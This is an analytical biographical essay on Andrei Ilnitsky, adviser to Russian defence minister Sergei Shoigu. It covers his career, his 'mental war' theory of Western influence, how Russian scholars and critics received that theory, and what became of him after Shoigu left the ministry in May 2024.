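# Andrei Ilnitsky: career and role as adviser to Russian defence minister Sergei Shoigu

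## Education, earlier posts and appointment: official and biographical records

Andrei Mikhailovich Ilnitsky is a Russian official and writer who advised Sergei Shoigu, Russia's defence minister from November 2012 to May 2024. He drew attention abroad in March 2021, when he told the military magazine *Arsenal Otechestva* ("Arsenal of the Fatherland") that the West was waging a "mental war" on Russia, which he defined as a war to destroy a society's self-consciousness and change its civilisational basis. Tétrault-Farber and Osborn reported his remarks for Reuters, and Shtepa (2021), in *Advisor to Russian Defense Minister Warns of ‘Mental War’*, examined them for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Shtepa gave Ilnitsky's job title but no other biographical details. The record of his career before the ministry is sparse, and much of it consists of titles without dates.

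### The minister, the ministry and the adviser's post

Shoigu was an experienced politician when he became defence minister. He ran the emergencies ministry from 1991 to 2012, was one of the leaders of the ruling party, United Russia, from its founding in December 2001 until November 2004, and governed Moscow Region, the province around the capital, for six months in 2012. He then ran the defence ministry for eleven and a half years. The Moscow Times describes his successor, Andrei Belousov, as a Kremlin economist (*Police Colonel General Replaces Russian Deputy Defense Minister, Reports Say*, 2026).

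Ilnitsky did not head either of the two bodies in Shoigu's ministry that were formally responsible for the subjects he spoke about. The Department of Information and Mass Communication handled the ministry's public statements. Its head, Igor Konashenkov, had been chief spokesman since August 2011, more than a year before Shoigu arrived. The Main Military-Political Directorate, which dates from 2018, handled political education and morale in the armed forces under a deputy minister.

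An adviser (*sovetnik*) works for the minister personally. Russia's 2004 law on the civil service puts assistants and advisers in a separate category of staff who help the head of a state body exercise his powers and cannot serve beyond his term. An adviser can brief the minister, draft for him and speak in public. Unlike a deputy minister, who runs part of the ministry and gives orders within it, he has no department or power of command, and his statements to the press do not bind the ministry.

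The importance of a post on a minister's personal staff depends on what the minister delegates. A biography on Moscow State University's website describes a graduate who spent seventeen years in the Soviet and Russian security services and became assistant (*pomoshchnik*) to the defence minister in 2001. He oversaw personnel matters and relations with the press, and received the rank of deputy minister only when he became head of the minister's office in 2004. His case shows that an aide could have substantial responsibilities without that rank. However, he served an earlier minister under a title slightly different from Ilnitsky's, so his duties do not indicate what Ilnitsky's were. It remains unconfirmed whether Shoigu ever gave Ilnitsky a similarly definite brief.

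Newspapers tend to inflate the post. The headline of *Unable to win on battlefield, West is now waging ‘mental war’*, an English-language report that survives on News Sniffer (a website that archives successive versions of news articles), attributes the "mental war" claim to "Moscow's Ministry of Defense". Its opening lines call Ilnitsky "a top Moscow official". Reuters was more exact, with "an adviser to Russia's defence minister". Shtepa has the right title in his headline but later writes of a "Russian military advisor", which a reader could easily take to mean an officer, although Ilnitsky's rank is civilian. Press reports are therefore good evidence that he held the post on a given day, but not of how much influence it gave him.

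### Degree, academic title and rank

The most detailed list of Ilnitsky's qualifications is in the author note to his article *Обеспечение субъектности в «серой зоне»* ("Ensuring Agency in the Gray Zone"), published in the first 2026 issue of the Russian journal *Vlast* ("Power"). According to the note, he is a candidate of technical sciences, a senior researcher at the defence ministry's Military University, an active state counsellor of the Russian Federation, third class, and a member of the presidium of the Council on Foreign and Defence Policy, a Moscow association of foreign-policy specialists. The note ends by listing "senior researcher" a second time, with the initials of the Soviet Higher Attestation Commission.

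"Candidate" is the lower of the two Russian research degrees, roughly equivalent to a doctorate elsewhere. "Technical sciences" means engineering in the widest sense, so Ilnitsky trained as an engineer or applied scientist, not as a historian, political scientist or soldier. The note does not give his university, field, thesis subject or the year of the degree.

The reference to the Attestation Commission gives a rough date for Ilnitsky's title of "senior researcher". The commission was the state body that confirmed degrees and academic titles, including this one, which was also an ordinary job name in research institutes. Since the Soviet Union ended in December 1991, he must have earned the title by about then. It normally went to people who already had the candidate's degree, so his degree is probably Soviet too. This makes him a working researcher in the last years of the USSR, the earliest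 point in his career that a document supports.

The English version of the same note describes Ilnitsky as "Senior Researcher at the Higher Attestation Commission of the USSR", which wrongly implies that the commission employed him.

Author notes also have a more general weakness because writers usually supply them and editors seldom check them. The risk of a false claim is modest for a degree. Soviet candidates had to circulate a printed abstract of the thesis with their full name, the institute and the year, and the big Russian libraries keep these abstracts. An invented degree would therefore be fairly easy to expose, unless the thesis was secret, as many Soviet engineering theses were. If the abstract turned up, it would also supply most of what the note leaves out.

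The Ilnitsky who wrote the *Vlast* article can be soundly identified as the minister's adviser, although the surname is not rare. He cites as his own work "Mental War of Russia", a 2021 article in *Voennaya mysl* ("Military Thought"), the defence ministry's journal of military theory, and says the systematic study of the idea in Russian military science began with it. The rank also matches. Kseniya Kirillova, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, calls the minister's adviser a "Third-Class State Counsellor" when describing a lecture he gave on 7 August at the monastery of Optina Pustyn. Her article does not give the year, but she treats the Wagner mutiny of June 2023 as recent news.

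Her translation omits the word "active". Russian civil servants hold ranks, much as military officers do, and "active state counsellor" (*deistvitelny gosudarstvenny sovetnik*) belongs to a higher series than "state counsellor". The active ranks go with the top group of federal civil-service posts, and the president ordinarily confers them. These ranks are federal. Russia's regions have separate ranks for their own officials, and a political party cannot confer any because it is not part of the state. Ilnitsky's rank therefore points to senior service in a federal body. The only federal civil-service post that other sources confirm for him is that of adviser, so he may well have earned the rank there. A presidential decree conferring the rank would show when he received it and would be stronger evidence than author notes.

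### The years before the ministry, and the date of appointment

About thirty years separate the Soviet research title from the interview of March 2021. It remains unconfirmed when Ilnitsky left research, who employed him afterwards, and whether he held office in a party or a regional government. The *Vlast* note lists only his present positions and the titles that a person keeps for life. It omits every former job, including that of adviser to the minister, which he certainly held, so the absence of a party or regional post is not evidence that he never had one.

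Other records could fill the gap. Party and regional government websites usually give an official's exact title and often his start date, but staff remove or rewrite the page when he leaves, so an archived copy is better than a current one. Local newspapers from the time have the advantage that Ilnitsky's later career could not have influenced their reporting. Until the war in Ukraine, Russian ministries also published officials' annual income and property declarations, which list each official's job title. These would show the first year in which Ilnitsky appeared as adviser, but not the month or who recommended him.

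The appointment order would be the best evidence, but it is also the hardest to obtain. Russia's president appoints deputy defence ministers by public decree, whereas an adviser normally needs only an internal ministry order, which the ministry does not have to announce.

Without the order, Ilnitsky's appointment can only be dated to within a span of more than eight years. He was already an adviser when *Arsenal Otechestva* interviewed him, which Shtepa dates to 31 March 2021. He can have joined Shoigu's staff no earlier than 6 November 2012, the day Shoigu took office, because an adviser's term ends with his minister's. Even if he had advised the previous minister, Shoigu would have had to appoint him afresh. According to Kirillova's report, he was still in the post in August 2023, nine months before Shoigu left. These reports therefore establish a little over two years of service. He may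 have served much longer. A military magazine interviewed him at length on national strategy, so he was perhaps unlikely to be new to the job, but that is a guess.

### Did party or regional ties bring him to Shoigu?

A civilian engineer is not an obvious choice for a defence minister's personal staff, and political acquaintance could be one explanation. The likely sources are United Russia, which Shoigu had led, and Moscow Region, which he had governed. Andrei Vorobyov held posts in both. He ran the party's Central Executive Committee, its full-time administrative staff, from 2005 to 2012, and then succeeded Shoigu as governor. Anyone who had worked for Vorobyov in either place could have met Shoigu through him.

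There is good evidence beyond the dates that Vorobyov was close to Shoigu. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, obtained the seating plan for an anniversary party of Tatyana Shevtsova, a deputy defence minister. It describes the governor as a regular guest at gatherings of Shoigu's inner circle, along with Timur Ivanov, another deputy minister, who is now serving a thirteen-year prison sentence. This is relevant to Ilnitsky only if he worked for Vorobyov or moved in the same circle, and evidence of either is still missing.

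Shoigu took people with him when he changed posts. Janes, the defence intelligence company, describes three of his senior officials as a closely knit team and notes that one of them, Ruslan Tsalikov, had served under him since 2000. Tsalikov was Shoigu's deputy in Moscow Region in 2012, stood in as governor when Shoigu left, and later became his first deputy at the defence ministry. In his case the personal tie is documented, because he followed Shoigu from one institution to the next. Shoigu was not the only minister to work with former subordinates. The Moscow Times notes that Savelyev, a deputy defence minister under Belousov, had been deputy minister of economic development from 2008 to 2014, partly under Belousov.

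The general practice makes it plausible that Ilnitsky was appointed through a personal connection, but it does not show that he was. The dates also support the idea less than they first seem to. Shoigu remained a senior figure in United Russia, but he stopped being one of its leaders in November 2004, before Vorobyov took over the party staff. In Moscow Region, Vorobyov governed after Shoigu, so an official who joined the regional government under Vorobyov might never have worked with Shoigu. Even a confirmed post in the party staff or the regional government would not prove that Ilnitsky was introduced to Shoigu that way.

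Ilnitsky could also have come to the minister's notice through the Council on Foreign and Defence Policy, which brings together officials, scholars and journalists. A seat on its presidium would have put him in regular contact with people who advise the government. But the *Vlast* note gives his membership as of 2026 without the year he joined, so he may have gained the seat because of his work at the ministry. His technical training is another possible route, but there is even less evidence for it.

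Shtepa and Kirillova both wrote about Ilnitsky as the minister's adviser, but neither explains how he got the job. The party and regional explanation is inferred from the careers of Shoigu and Vorobyov. Testing it properly would require a dated record of Ilnitsky in party or regional office, and a statement from him, Shoigu or a colleague about who made the introduction.

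## His public work as adviser: interviews, articles and responses

Ilnitsky's earliest documented public work as adviser is the "mental war" interview of March 2021, though he may have spoken publicly in that role before then. He made the same argument on television that spring, and by September 2022 he had published at least four articles in which he developed it into a theory and called for a state strategy based on it.

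### The March 2021 interview

Shtepa dates the interview to 31 March 2021, but a copy of an English story by RT, a Russian state-funded broadcaster, quotes it and is timestamped 25 March. The interview was therefore available by then, and 31 March may be when the magazine put it on its website. News Sniffer has two versions of RT's story, saved 25 days apart, and both quote Ilnitsky in the same words.

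According to RT, Ilnitsky said that Western governments knew the size of Russia's rocket arsenal and the quality of its troops, so there was little or no prospect of armed conflict between the two sides in the next ten years. He said this had led to a new type of war, mental war, which destroys a society's self-consciousness, whereas classical war destroys the enemy's manpower and cyber war destroys its infrastructure.

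Ilnitsky thought this damage was worse than the other kinds because a country can restore its manpower and infrastructure, but "the evolution of consciousness cannot be reversed" (Shtepa's translation). He said the consequences also take at least a generation to appear, and by then it is too late to repair them.

The delay makes the theory very hard to test, because the absence of visible harm in 2021 is no evidence against harm that takes a generation to appear. Ilnitsky also needed some way to tell a hostile operation from ordinary cultural change, such as young Russians coming to prefer foreign films. Neither RT nor Shtepa quotes him offering one, or giving any evidence of a Western plan.

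The interview came out while Russia was massing troops near Ukraine. Shtepa saw a parallel with 2014, when the Kremlin accused the West of aggression while Russia was annexing Crimea. Ilnitsky's forecast was about war between Russia and the West, so the full-scale invasion of Ukraine eleven months later did not strictly refute it. But the invasion fits poorly with his larger idea that attacks on consciousness were replacing attacks on armies and territory, since Russia itself attacked Ukraine's army and territory.

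Ilnitsky proposed a "sovereign internet", meaning a Russian network under state control, and a block on foreign social networks. He also called for "regional connectivity", praised the "imperial order" and urged Russia to prepare for a "geo-strategic revanche".

Shtepa replied that the real targets of the "mental war" are Russians who want to live in a modern society. He argued that the authorities treat them as pro-Western even when they ask only for the rights in Russia's constitution. He cited regional politics, where the law requires free elections for governors but the Kremlin in practice appoints them, and where most cities no longer elect their mayors directly. These examples show that the state restricts its citizens, but they are little evidence of what Ilnitsky intended. Ilnitsky's own proposals support Shtepa's view better, because a sovereign internet and a ban on foreign social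 networks would change what Russians can read and have almost no effect on Americans.

Shtepa also questioned whether Russia has a single "civilisational basis" for an enemy to destroy. He wrote that it changed at least twice in the twentieth century, in 1917 and 1991, and that in the Gorbachev and Yeltsin years Russians wanted their country to resemble the developed world and integrate with it. This is a serious objection to the definition, although a believer in mental war could answer that foreign influence caused both changes.

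Shtepa's criticism of Ilnitsky on regional connectivity was more practical. He argued that empires centralise, whereas links between regions require equal partners with common interests. Russia has almost no direct highways between regions, air passengers often have to change planes in Moscow, and regional governments depend on subsidies from the centre. In Shtepa's view, Ilnitsky was therefore contradicting himself by asking for both an empire and stronger links between regions.

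### Television, the Kremlin and Kortunov

Ilnitsky made similar remarks to Spas, the Russian Orthodox Church's television channel. Tétrault-Farber and Osborn reported them for Reuters after President Biden called Putin a killer and before Washington announced its next sanctions, so between 17 March and 15 April 2021. "A war is being waged for people's minds," Ilnitsky said. He accused the United States of using economic and "informational" measures to undermine Putin, the presidency, the army, the Church and young people. He said it was using these measures because an armed confrontation with a nuclear power was unrealistic.

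Ilnitsky was more tentative about the name than the headlines suggested. In the Reuters translation, he called the new warfare "mental war" "for the sake of argument".

Reuters asked the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, whether he agreed that Washington was waging a psychological war against Russia. "A deliberate policy to contain and keep Russia down is being pursued," he replied, calling it constant and "visible to the naked eye". Peskov thus endorsed the complaint that the West was hostile, but his reply, as Tétrault-Farber and Osborn quote it, does not include Ilnitsky's term or the claim that the West was trying to change Russian consciousness.

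A few months earlier, Peskov had spoken about the West quite differently. According to RT's story on Ilnitsky, in late 2020 Peskov described Russian culture as fundamentally compatible with Western European civilisation and said it would be "stupid" to treat the West badly. RT also noted that foreign minister Sergei Lavrov had complained in December 2020 of a hybrid war over the reputation of Russia's Covid-19 vaccines. Senior officials were therefore already accusing the West of non-military attacks, and had their own terms for them.

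Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, put the accusation to Andrey Kortunov, then director general of the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. Its reporters named Ilnitsky in their introduction but asked about "psychological war", and Kortunov did not mention Ilnitsky in his answers. "There is nothing new about psychological wars," Kortunov wrote. He said ancient kings and warlords had used deception and exaggeration to break an enemy's will to fight. But states now used such methods in peacetime too, he wrote, and information technology now let them aim a message at a chosen audience.

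This only partly answers Ilnitsky. Psychological warfare usually means demoralising an opponent, but he was alleging a lasting change in the nature of a society. Kortunov's remarks on "colour revolutions", the street protests that have brought down several post-Soviet governments, are more relevant. A change of regime "cannot come from nowhere", he wrote. A country must first have serious political, social, economic or ethnic problems that its leaders have long left unresolved. Psychological war can publicise those problems and weaken the leadership's legitimacy. On this view, foreign pressure exploits existing discontent, so a government that wants to be safe from it has to deal with the causes.

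The two men also wanted different outcomes. Ilnitsky spoke of revanche, while Kortunov proposed a "psychological peace", in which states would agree on what they may and may not do in international information exchange. Kortunov expected the West to be reluctant at first, but thought everybody would lose if psychological wars continued.

In an interview with Vyacheslav Sutyrin, editor-in-chief of Eurasia.Expert, Ilnitsky argued that to win, Russia needed to adopt the ideology of a "people's empire", master "humanitarian technologies of influence" and strengthen its relations with allies. *Mental Warfare and National Security* (Ksenofontov, 2022) explains humanitarian technologies as ways of changing people's values and sense of meaning; the term has nothing to do with aid. Ilnitsky was thus recommending that Russia learn methods close to those he accused the West of using.

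### The articles

Two scholars quote Ilnitsky's articles at length. Ksenofontov teaches at Belarus's Military Academy, and Elena Obrinskaya, who quotes the articles in *Mental Warfare as a Phenomenon of Modern Geopolitics* (2024), teaches at the Crimean branch of a Russian interior ministry university. Both give page numbers, and their wording agrees where they quote the same passage, so the quotations are probably accurate. But both accept his theory, and neither had much reason to pick out its weak points.

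Ilnitsky wrote one of the 2021 articles, "The Geopolitical Space of Russia's National Security", with D. G. Evstafiev. It appeared in that year's second issue of *Voenny akademichesky zhurnal* ("Military Academic Journal"). Obrinskaya quotes its definition of the new war, which is almost the same as the one in the interview. What the two men proposed in the article remains unconfirmed.

The fullest statement of the theory is "Mental War of Russia", in the eighth 2021 issue of *Voennaya mysl*. As Ksenofontov summarises it, the attacker's strategic aims are to rewrite or erase a country's history, reshape its education system and destroy its traditions, faith and basic values. The attack has two stages, ideological influence followed by the manipulation of society, and two components. One component alters what people know, through news, opinion research, school and university courses, television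 and archives. The other implants moods and opinions that people accept without noticing. Ksenofontov adds that both components actively use artificial intelligence, but he does not quote the paper on this point, so it may be his own interpretation.

Ilnitsky now put the time needed at ten to fifteen years, which he still called a generational scale. That is shorter than "at least a generation" usually means, and would make the theory somewhat easier to check. For example, a campaign that began in 2010 should have had visible results by 2025. But he would still have needed to specify which results to look for and how to rule out other causes.

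His remedy in the article was for the state to give priority to health care, fundamental education, territorial connectivity and security, which he presented as the basis of an ideology of national development. He also wanted a single system for forecasting threats in education, culture, the economy, science and defence. He argued that internal and external threats had become inseparable. This principle matters more than the list of priorities because officials can use it to treat a domestic dispute over a school textbook as a question of national defence.

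"The Strategy of Russia's Mental Security" followed in the fourth 2022 issue of *Voennaya mysl*, soon after the invasion of Ukraine. Ilnitsky now defined mental war in more military terms, as a coordinated set of operations to "occupy" the enemy's consciousness, paralyse his will and demoralise his army and society. He described a blitzkrieg in which the attacker uses the victim's elite and media to bring down the state's institutions and armed forces. He considered victory complete when the defeated people had adopted the victor's values.

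The article's main proposal was a national strategy of mental security, based on traditional spiritual and moral values, to coordinate the work of state bodies. Ilnitsky also wanted Russia to move from defensive tactics to an offensive strategy. The passages that Ksenofontov and Obrinskaya quote do not explain what the offensive would involve, or whether it would target foreign audiences or Russians.

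Ilnitsky returned to *Arsenal Otechestva* in its fourth issue of 2022 with "The Empire of Truth versus the Empire of Lies", which his website carried on 7 September. *Philosophical and Anthropological Approach to Understanding the Phenomenon of Mental Wars* (Andrei Kovalev, 2023) quotes the article's main addition to the theory, a scheme of three levels. Information campaigns are tactical and last from days to months. Cognitive operations belong to the operational level, between tactics and strategy, and last from weeks to a year. Psychological war is strategic and takes years or decades. The scheme borrows the army's standard way of classifying operations, but in the quoted passage the levels differ only in name and duration.

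### How scholars used the term

All three scholars use "mental war" as an established concept, but they disagree on how much credit Ilnitsky deserves for it.

Obrinskaya gives Ilnitsky the most credit, calling him "perhaps" the pioneer of the systematic analysis of mental war as an offensive strategy against Russia. This supports his later claim to have been first, though she bases her judgement largely on his writings. She also shows that related ideas are older. In 2005 P. I. Sidorov wrote about "psychic terrorism" by totalitarian sects, and later about the "mental immunity" of whole peoples. Two other Russian authors published an article on Russia's "mental security" in 2017, five years before Ilnitsky proposed a strategy for it.

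Kovalev, who works at a St Petersburg branch of the presidential academy for civil servants, says the term attracted more attention after Ilnitsky's statement. He traces the concept to Erich Ludendorff, the German general who published a book on total war in 1935. As Kovalev summarises him, Ludendorff discussed how an enemy might break a nation's unity, which makes him a forerunner at most. Kovalev leaves Ilnitsky out of his list of the main Russian scholars in the field. Yet Kovalev's list of the enemy's chief targets (Putin, the presidency, the Church, the armed forces and young people) is the one Ilnitsky gave Spas, with the security agencies added. Kovalev names no source for the list, so he may have borrowed it, or it may have been commonplace by 2023.

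Ksenofontov cites Ilnitsky alongside I. N. Karavaev, a doctor of military sciences who published his own "concept of mental war" in *Voennaya mysl* in 2022. Ksenofontov then derives "laws" of mental war from Soviet and Russian writing on the laws of ordinary war. For example, he adapts the law that political aims determine the use of military force into one in which the aggressor's geopolitical aims determine the use of "mental violence". He anticipates the complaint that he is multiplying terms and replies that the substance matters more than the vocabulary. But he offers little evidence that the laws still hold once their nouns are changed.

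Obrinskaya uses 1917 to make the opposite point to Shtepa's. She suggests that destructive foreign influence on Russian minds contributed to the Decembrist revolt of 1825 and led to both revolutions of 1917. If every upheaval in Russian history can count as an earlier mental attack, it is hard to think of an event that would contradict the theory. However, she comes close to Kortunov's argument when she writes that a nation becomes vulnerable only when it is already in a systemic crisis.

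The term spread well beyond one magazine interview, to scholars at institutions that train army officers, police and civil servants. It influenced what academics write, but none of the three describes a ministry acting on it.

### Did he state or shape policy?

Ilnitsky spoke publicly as a named adviser, and journalists abroad probably noticed the interview mainly because of his title.

There is much less reason to think that he was stating ministry policy, since an adviser's words do not bind the ministry. Publication in the ministry's journal gave his ideas a more official setting, but its editors were evidently hosting a discussion, since they had printed Karavaev's separate theory one issue before Ilnitsky's second article. Ilnitsky was urging the state to adopt a strategy it did not have, and two years later Obrinskaya still described that strategy as something he was pressing for.

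His influence on policy is harder to judge. The best opportunity to use his term "mental war" came on 2 July 2021, a little over three months after the interview, when Putin approved a new National Security Strategy. According to Obrinskaya, neither that document nor any other state programme mentioned mental war as of 2024, although she thought all its components were there. Russia and Belarus adopted a joint military doctrine in November 2021. In the passages Ksenofontov quotes from it, the two countries warn about the hostile use of information technology but do not use Ilnitsky's term.

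Russia did take some of the measures he wanted, but the timing gives little reason to credit him. Its "sovereign internet" law had been in force since November 2019, and the communications regulator began slowing down Twitter two weeks before RT reported the interview. Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in March 2022, when the invasion of Ukraine had given it a much more immediate motive. Putin's decree of November 2022 on protecting traditional values resembles the strategy of mental security, but the culture ministry had published a draft that January, before Ilnitsky's article appeared.

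Similar language is also weak evidence of influence. Darczewska, in *Capturing minds and reshaping the world*, a study for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, argues that the wartime story of Russia as the victim of a Western conspiracy has deep historical and cultural roots. Ilnitsky and the Kremlin could both have drawn on that tradition without either influencing the other. Putin also used at least one phrase before Ilnitsky did, calling the West an "empire of lies" in his speech of 24 February 2022, months before Ilnitsky put the phrase in a title.

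It is unconfirmed whether Shoigu ever used the term "mental war" in an order or a speech. If he did, that would be the most direct sign that Ilnitsky had persuaded him. The term is absent from state strategy, but Ilnitsky may still have persuaded him, since an adviser gives much of his advice in private and a minister can follow it without adopting the adviser's vocabulary.

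## After Shoigu's removal in May 2024: appointments, titles and bylines

No known source records what happened to Ilnitsky when Shoigu left the defence ministry. His appointment should have ended with Shoigu's, but the new minister was free to appoint him again. By January 2026 Ilnitsky was a researcher at the ministry's Military University and probably no longer an adviser.

### The change of minister

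On 12 May 2024 Putin made Shoigu secretary of the Security Council, which brings together the president and the country's senior security officials. The new defence minister was Andrei Belousov, an economist with no earlier connection to the ministry.

Many of Shoigu's deputies were removed soon after he was. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Defense Minister Andrei Belousov's Team Sees New Players*, published in June 2024, reports that Yuri Sadovenko, the ministry's chief of staff, lost his post in May. On 17 June Putin dismissed four more deputy ministers: Ruslan Tsalikov, Nikolai Pankov, Pavel Popov and Tatyana Shevtsova. Leonid Gornin came from the finance ministry to take over the military budget, which Shevtsova had managed for more than fourteen years. Oleg Savelyev, an auditor at the Accounts Chamber, succeeded Sadovenko. The other newcomers were Pavel Fradkov, whose father had been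 prime minister and head of foreign intelligence, and Anna Tsivileva, Putin's second cousin.

Belousov's arrival could have led to the replacement of at most eight of the twelve deputy ministers, not the ten reported in the same article. The article names four deputies from before his time who were still in office: Valery Gerasimov, Andrei Bulyga, Alexei Krivoruchko and Viktor Goremykin. It names only five who left and four who arrived. Ten may be the number of posts that were filled, since the article also reports two vacancies.

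Even an exact count would be weak evidence about Ilnitsky. Deputy ministers can stay when a minister leaves, as Gerasimov did, but an adviser needs a new appointment, which Belousov could give or withhold regardless of what happened to the deputies. Savelyev's appointment is perhaps the most relevant of these changes, because a ministry's chief of staff probably has some say in who works for the minister. But there is no evidence of what Savelyev or Belousov decided about Ilnitsky.

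Eurasia Daily Monitor expected the ministry's staff to resist Belousov out of loyalty to Shoigu, which would have given Belousov a reason to choose his own advisers. However, the article mainly discussed resistance to his orders and to changes in arms procurement, and Ilnitsky, as a writer on ideology, was poorly placed to obstruct either.

### From adviser to researcher

The latest confirmed description of Ilnitsky as the minister's adviser is in an article Kirillova wrote for CEPA in August 2023 about his lecture at Optina Pustyn. Most of his listeners were from the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. He told them that the West's main goal was to destroy Russia, called Putin a "czar", and said that the "Russian cultural code", not elections, determined the country's destiny. Later uses of the title may exist, so the article does not show when he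 stopped being an adviser.

The earliest confirmed description of Ilnitsky without that title is the author note in his 2026 *Vlast* article. He was still working on the article on 17 January that year, when he last checked its web references. The note lists only the research post at the Military University, and no job with the defence minister or at the Security Council.

The omission is fairly good evidence that he had left the minister's staff, since someone who still lists an academic title from the Soviet Union would be unlikely to leave out a current job advising the defence minister. The note is much less useful for dating his departure, because it and Kirillova's article are 29 months apart and Ilnitsky could have stopped being an adviser at any time between them.

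It is also unclear when he joined the Military University, which trains political officers, lawyers and interpreters, among others. Russian civil servants may do other paid work if it creates no conflict of interest, so he could have held the research post while he was still advising Shoigu.

The articles he published between these dates could narrow the gap, because journals usually print the author's current post. In his *Vlast* article, he cites four of his own from 2024 and 2025. The list below contains those four and the *Vlast* article, and may be incomplete.

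| Issue | Article | Journal | Co-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 2, 2024 | "The Battle for the Russian World" | *Rossiyskaya Federatsiya* | None |
| No. 3, 2024 | "Antichrist as Technology" | *Rossiyskaya Federatsiya* | None |
| No. 10, 2024 | "Deep War" | *Mezhdunarodnaya zhizn* | O. S. Yanovsky |
| No. 3, 2025 | "The Wave-Particle Theory of Mental War" | *Voenny akademichesky zhurnal* | S. S. Simakov |
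| No. 1, 2026 | "Ensuring Agency in the Gray Zone" | *Vlast* | None |

"Deep War" is the most promising article. It appeared in the tenth issue of 2024 of *Mezhdunarodnaya zhizn* ("International Affairs"), a monthly associated with the foreign ministry, so it should date from October, five months after Shoigu left. The two articles in *Rossiyskaya Federatsiya* ("Russian Federation") may be too early to help.

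News outlets often keep using an official's old title after he has left, either because they copy it from earlier stories or because it makes him sound more important. A 2025 press report that called Ilnitsky "adviser to the defence minister" would therefore not show that he worked for Belousov. An announcement by the ministry, or a report that named Belousov as his minister, would be better evidence. The phrase "former adviser" is more reliable than the old title because a writer has to deliberately change the title to use it, but it would only show that Ilnitsky had left by the date of the report.

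### Where he could have gone

Ilnitsky may have stayed on as an adviser under Belousov for some months, though there is no positive evidence that he did. His post at the Military University shows that he kept a connection with the ministry, but the university employs many people who have never advised a minister. The *Vlast* note makes it unlikely that he was still an adviser in January 2026.

A move to the Security Council would fit Shoigu's habit of taking trusted people with him. Press reports on his aides there name Pavel Konovalchik and then Andrei Kozlov, so Ilnitsky is unlikely to have had their job. He could still have had a different one, because the secretary can have several assistants at once, as well as junior staff whom journalists seldom notice. The *Vlast* note mentions no Security Council job, which is stronger evidence against the move, but again only for early 2026.

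The Security Council also has a scientific council, an advisory body that includes academics. T-invariant, a Russian-language publication about science, analysed the scientific council's 174 members in April 2024. It is unconfirmed whether Ilnitsky was one of them. Even if he was, that would not show that he had followed Shoigu, who became the Security Council's secretary a month later.

The third possibility, that Ilnitsky left state service, fits the note best. Civilian researchers at a ministry's university are public employees but not civil servants, and officials keep their civil-service rank when they leave. He could therefore have left the civil service and still worked for a ministry institution. He may have retired from government, since anyone who had earned the title of senior researcher by 1991 was probably in his sixties or older by 2024. But the note contains no leaving date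 or reason, and it is unknown whether he chose to leave.

His seat on the presidium of the Council on Foreign and Defence Policy gives him access to officials, though it is not a state post. Blauvelt (2026), in *Will to Peace or Will to Victory?*, describes the council's assembly outside Moscow in May 2026, which foreign minister Sergei Lavrov addressed. Participants are allowed to describe the discussions in general terms but not to attribute remarks to anyone, so if Ilnitsky spoke there, the public record would probably not show it. Blauvelt also questions whether dissenting views at such meetings can influence policy in such a centralised state.

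### His recent writing

In the *Vlast* article, Ilnitsky applies his theory to the "grey zone", a condition of neither war nor peace in which the old international rules no longer hold. He argues that Russia has two problems there. The first is that power in the West has become so diffuse that Russia cannot tell whom to negotiate with or who would guarantee an agreement. The second is that Russia discusses its own politics in terms borrowed from the West, such as "democratisation" and "human rights", which he considers foreign to its traditions.

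He has also revised his three-level scheme. Mental war is now at the strategic level, where he had put psychological war in 2022, and the main target is now trust between the state and society. He writes that information campaigns destroy trust at once, while mental war destroys it slowly but irreversibly. The focus on trust could make the theory easier to test, since pollsters regularly measure trust in governments, but Ilnitsky proposes no measure of his own.

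Much of the article's new language comes from physics. Ilnitsky quotes Putin's remark in autumn 2025 that understanding the world requires a philosophy of complexity, similar to quantum mechanics. He then compares the grey zone, as a combination of war and peace, to superposition, in which a quantum system is in a combination of states. He says this is a metaphor, but he also recommends forecasting methods analogous to Schrödinger's equation. Physicists can use that equation to calculate probabilities because they can specify the system's state and the forces acting on it. Ilnitsky does not explain what the equivalents would be for a society, so the analogy does not provide a method of forecasting.

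He is more critical of Russian policy than a minister's adviser would normally be in print. He writes that Russia still treats the West as a partner because of an outdated assumption, and that its foreign policy is directed "by inertia" towards a "Yalta 2.0", meaning a new settlement among the great powers. He also accuses President Trump of caring more about his image than about peace in Ukraine. This criticism does not reliably show that Ilnitsky had left government, because people close to the state can evidently disagree with its policy, at least on some occasions. At the assembly that Blauvelt describes, members of a panel argued openly for ending the war, although opponents accused them of treason.

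Ilnitsky was also still calling for the mental security strategy he had proposed in 2022, so whatever access he had to Shoigu or Belousov had not been enough to get it adopted.

Other ministry officials also speak about the West in ideological terms, including Goremykin, who took over the Main Military-Political Directorate in 2022. In June 2026 RT's Russian service reported his speech to an anti-fascist congress in Minsk, where he said that a new generation of Western leaders was obsessed with inflicting a strategic defeat on Russia. He called them descendants of wartime collaborators and accused them of arming Ukraine under Nazi banners. The remarks RT quoted do not include the term "mental war". Goremykin did not replace Ilnitsky, since he was already a deputy minister when Ilnitsky was advising Shoigu.
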